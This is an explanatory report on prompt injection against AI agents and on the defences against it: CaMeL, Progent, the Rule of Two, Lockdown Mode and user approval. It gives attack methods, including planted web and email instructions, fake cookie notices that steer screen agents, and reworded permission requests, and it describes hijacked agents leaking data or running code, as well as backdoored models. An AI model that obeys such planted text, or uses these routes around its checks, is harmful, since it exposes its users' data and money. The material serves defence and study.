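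An attack tailored to one product can succeed more often than a benchmark suggests. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) asked a coding agent based on Fable 5 to summarise a software project that contained only a simple description. In some of ten trials, the agent ran untrusted code without asking. In two others it looked more closely and refused, and safety classifiers reacted in four. veganmosfet, who had studied the product, succeeded considerably more often than attackers on Gray Swan's test, who beat Fable 5 only 2.8% of the time when given 15 tries. But ten trials of one refined attack can't give a general success rate, and veganmosfet thought that Fable 5 was probably more robust than Opus 4.8.

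A low success rate also offers less protection when an attacker can reach many people. Injections succeed against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts. At that rate, an attacker who sent one email containing an injection to each of 10,000 people whose assistants read their email would hijack about 20 assistants. A real attacker would also send the best injection they had, whereas the 0.2% is an average over many.

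### Injections on the open web

Laboratory tests measure how well an attack could work. Researchers have also searched the web for planted instructions to learn how often people attempt these attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two such searches, one by Google and one by the security company Forcepoint.

Google looked for prompt injections in a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, concentrating on blogs, forums, comment sections and other static pages. Much of what it found was harmless. Some site owners had planted jokes that change an assistant's tone, and others asked assistants to tell readers to check the facts. The malicious instructions were meant to promote a site in search results, keep agents away from a page, extract secrets such as access keys, or delete a user's files. Google scanned several editions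 of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

A 32% rise in three months is fast, and it would triple the number in about a year if it continued. But the percentage doesn't show how many pages there were, since a rise from 100 to 132 and a rise from 100,000 to 132,000 are both 32%. Two points in time also can't show whether the trend will last.

Forcepoint searched for pages containing stock phrases addressed to language models. One page gave complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money, and another tried to steer agents to a donation link. Other pages seemed to be a trial run to find out which systems would respond. Neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

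Both searches could miss many attacks. Google left out social media, and a public archive contains no private emails, shared documents, calendar invitations or chat messages, which are what office assistants read most. A page can also show a crawler different text from what it shows an agent. A search for stock phrases finds the crudest attacks, but many of the injections that beat the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study read like ordinary business instructions. The reported "little sophistication" may therefore reflect the limits of the search as much as the attackers' skill.

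The scans count attempted injections, whether or not any agent read or obeyed the planted instructions. They can therefore include attempts that harmed nobody because no agent visited the page.

### Demonstrations and attacks with victims

Most of the famous cases are demonstrations. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files. A single email could make Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Security researchers found an injection flaw and other serious flaws in OpenAI's Atlas within days of its release, according to ITPro, and analysts at Gartner advised companies to ban AI browsers. The Fable 5 experiment was also a demonstration, since veganmosfet attacked only their own agent.

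Demonstrations show that an attack can work on a real product, but not that criminals use it. Companies often fix the flaw before the public hears about it.

Real attempts are easier to find than confirmed victims. Akdemir and Levy collected CVs in which job applicants had hidden instructions to recruitment software. The malicious chat templates on Hugging Face targeted real users' coding agents, and the payment pages that Forcepoint found were live. But the templates and payment pages don't by themselves show that anyone's agent was hijacked or that anyone lost money.

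Few victims have been documented, possibly because attackers still find ordinary phishing and stolen passwords more profitable, particularly while few people let an agent spend money or send messages unsupervised. Some attacks may also succeed without anyone noticing. A hijacked assistant acts through the user's own account, so a stolen file can look in the logs like one the user asked the assistant to send. To tell the difference, an investigator would need a record of what the assistant had read just before it acted, and a search of public web pages can't supply that.

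## Can limits on what an agent may do contain an injection, and at what price?

A hijacked assistant can steal a file only if it can read the file and has a way to send it out. No defence inside the model has stopped every attack, so many security engineers now assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and limit what it can do when that happens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as a problem of authorisation instead of content. Software outside the model decides which actions to allow, regardless of what the model has read.

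### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The recruitment assistant from the earlier example meets all three if it reads strangers' CVs, searches the company's mail and sends messages. If it lacked even one of them, a CV couldn't make it leak the mail.

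The third ability is the easiest to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still leak stolen text through the web address of an image it loads or a link the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers found such attacks. The companies usually responded by blocking the outgoing route. But users can recreate the danger by connecting tools from different suppliers, and sometimes one tool is enough. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public reports that anyone can write, open private projects, and publish their contents.

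Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it includes actions such as deleting a record. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

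Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real mail, or require a person to approve any draft to an untrusted recipient. Each restriction stops the theft but also removes something the user wanted. What an agent is allowed to do can also change during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

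### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The task needs all three abilities, since other people may have written in the notes.

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting such an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and controls the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. This keeps instructions injected into the notes from reaching the privileged model, but they can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant will send the document there.

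CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on where data goes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, send it. It writes the whole program before anything opens the notes.
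2. A special interpreter runs the program. It tags each piece of data with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
3. The quarantined model extracts the name and address from the notes. Both inherit the notes' tags.
4. Before each action, ordinary code compares the tags with a policy. The policy for email might require a trusted recipient who is allowed to read the document.

The result depends on what the attacker has written in the notes:

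| Planted text | Result |
|---|---|
| An order to delete the user's files | Blocked, because the program has no step that deletes anything |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | Blocked, or held until the user approves it |
| The name of a different document | Bob gets the wrong document, if the policy lets him read it |
| A false account of the meeting | Any summary of the notes may repeat it |

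The check in the second row would also hold Bob's real address for the user's approval if the assistant didn't already have it. The interpreter can trace the address to the notes but can't determine whose it is.

CaMeL's designers also found that information can leak indirectly. Narisetty and colleagues report that one of their demonstrations used an error that the attacker could cause. If a secret determines whether the program stops or continues, anyone who can see which happens learns something about the secret.

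### Gaps between agents and between branches

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A coordinator got the data from a database agent, whose database contained a planted instruction, and passed a summary to a messaging agent.

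The first two agents behaved correctly, because their planning models never saw the database's contents. But the coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the third agent. The third agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction as part of the request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and zero with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these fixed attacks are too easy to show how much CaMeL adds to the strongest models.

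A second gap appears in agents that operate a computer through the screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a program with branches for whatever might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that an attacker can steer the agent between these branches. For example, most plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click it and open the attacker's site without adding any step to the plan. The researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking a second vision model, but their attacks got past both defences.

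### The tasks an agent can no longer do

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL.

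Peters-Gill and colleagues later found larger losses when they gave five models 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Their repair for multi-agent systems lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. They had switched off the policies on where data may flow, so these losses come from the fixed plans and the restrictions on messages between agents.

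Policies can also block harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, without any attacks. It completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and the policies blocked at least 17 harmless ones. Many of the other failures came from poor plans, which a stronger model might avoid. Their own system checks each plan before it runs, so it can reject a bad one before the agent is partway through the task. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network.

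A fixed plan is least useful when the next step depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. A shop's checkout page may require the customer to log in first, and the agent has to follow that instruction even though it comes from a web page. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning. They wrote 60 tasks that all require it and tested CaMeL and two more flexible designs on them. Progent controls which tools the agent may use and can update the permissions during a task. DRIFT starts with a plan but can approve departures from it.

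| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to hijack. Its usefulness score of zero is also extreme, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan handles badly. Real work falls somewhere between their tasks and AgentDojo's. A company can estimate how much usefulness it would lose by counting how many of its tasks depend on instructions in fetched material.

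Screen-operating agents also lose much of their performance under these limits. Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counts as completed if any of five attempts works. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%. Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, a similar Microsoft design that calls the planning model again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

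### Least privilege under attack

Least privilege is the older and simpler principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. For example, an assistant that summarises mail needs permission to read messages but not to delete them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

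Progent applies this principle to each tool call. Ordinary code checks the call against a list of permitted actions. But a language model writes that list and may extend it as the agent works, so the model is an obvious target. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such defences, tested whether an attacker who knew the design could exploit this weakness.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write Progent's permissions. It combined the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications with every planted goal for that application, and was run three times. The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, to try to get the model to add it to the permitted actions.

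| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, perhaps because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers wrote only one attack by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues searched through many wordings. They also did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only actions that Progent already allowed, which Narisetty and colleagues consider the next experiment to run.

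The protection also reduced the share of users' tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Limits of this kind may work less well for agents that use a command line, because a command line can do almost anything, while a tool such as "send email" does only one thing. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to such an agent and tested five models. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success for any of them. With Progent, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Usefulness fell in most cases. GPT-4o mini completed 54% of its tasks without Progent and 17% with it.

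The researchers tested their own adaptations of the two systems, and they warn against applying the results to every version. Their scoring may also understate the benefit, because a language model reviewed each run and counted an attack as successful if the agent followed the planted instructions even partly. An agent that tried to leak a key but was stopped could therefore count as a success for the attacker.

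### What companies have adopted

SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* (written after April 2026) states that no mainstream software for running agents had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. Companies have adopted simpler limits. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026. Lockdown Mode switches off certain tools by fixed rule, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages in this mode, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

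Lockdown Mode mainly removes property C in Meta's rule. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reports that users lose the research and agent modes, file downloads, web images in ordinary replies, and network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor. On personal accounts, ChatGPT can still use data it has already copied from connected apps, but it can't access those apps live or change anything in them.

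Users can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat when they need the missing features. OpenAI doesn't expect most people to want the mode, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection*, that the extra security was for the small set of users who might need it.

### Asking the user

When a rule can't decide whether an action is safe, most of these designs ask a person. CaMeL asks about Bob's unfamiliar address, and Meta requires supervision for an agent with all three properties. This works if the person looks at the request and can judge it. An unfamiliar address is fairly easy to check, but the user may not understand a command that installs software.

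People also stop checking what they approve. Willison describes users who have approved so many requests that they say yes to everything, and mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jetlagged. Meta accepts that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and Narisetty and colleagues list approval fatigue among the unsolved problems. None of these sources measures how often users approve a harmful action by an agent, so the size of the problem is unknown.

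Tests of usefulness suggest how many approval requests a user might see. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 of 97 harmless tasks. If each block instead prompted a request, a user who gave the assistant 20 similar tasks daily would see three or four requests a day, or roughly 900 in a working year. Almost all would be harmless, and the user would learn to expect that.

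Some developers hand part of this work to software. Anthropic has made auto mode, the automatic review of risky actions mentioned earlier, the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, according to Willison's page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Software doesn't get tired, but if the reviewer is itself a language model, an injection may fool it too, which is the weakness the fixed rules were meant to avoid.

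### Harm within the limits

Limits on actions don't protect a user who acts on false text. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly left this problem out, and OpenAI warns that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still cause wrong answers in Lockdown Mode. For example, a hidden line in a CV can mislead a recruitment assistant that only scores applicants, and there is no forbidden action to block because the company wants it to produce scores.

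Similarly, a coding agent confined to one project folder can still write a security flaw into the code there. If the developer accepts the change and publishes the program, the flaw takes effect on other people's computers. The agent's limits don't apply there, so somebody has to review the code itself.

Permitted actions can do direct harm too. An agent that pays invoices has to take amounts and account numbers from documents strangers send. A company can cap payments and restrict them to known suppliers, but an attacker could still try to make the agent pay a false invoice from a known supplier twice.

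The limits also depend on correct labels. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, CaMeL treats it as the user's own words and the privileged model reads it. Narisetty and colleagues say that every system they surveyed under-specifies how these labels are assigned, and warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

### The same limits and a backdoored model

Limits on actions can also contain a backdoor from training, because a malicious command does nothing until software executes it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that even a perfectly backdoored model can't send a secret over a network connection it doesn't have, or delete a file it can only read. The command in Hu and colleagues' experiment has to download a script, so it fails on a machine that can't reach the attacker's server, even if nobody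 knows about the backdoor.

Some defences against prompt injection don't work against backdoors, however. CaMeL relies on the privileged model to write a plan free of malicious steps. If that model has a backdoor and the user's own request contains the trigger, such as an ordinary file path, the plan can include a malicious step from the start. Keeping untrusted text away from the agent doesn't help either, because the attacker's text already altered the model during training. Meta's example of a coding agent that reads only trusted material, but has access to production systems and can change them, would satisfy the Rule of Two and still be exposed. To contain a backdoor, network rules, file permissions and spending caps have to apply even when the model reads only trusted text.
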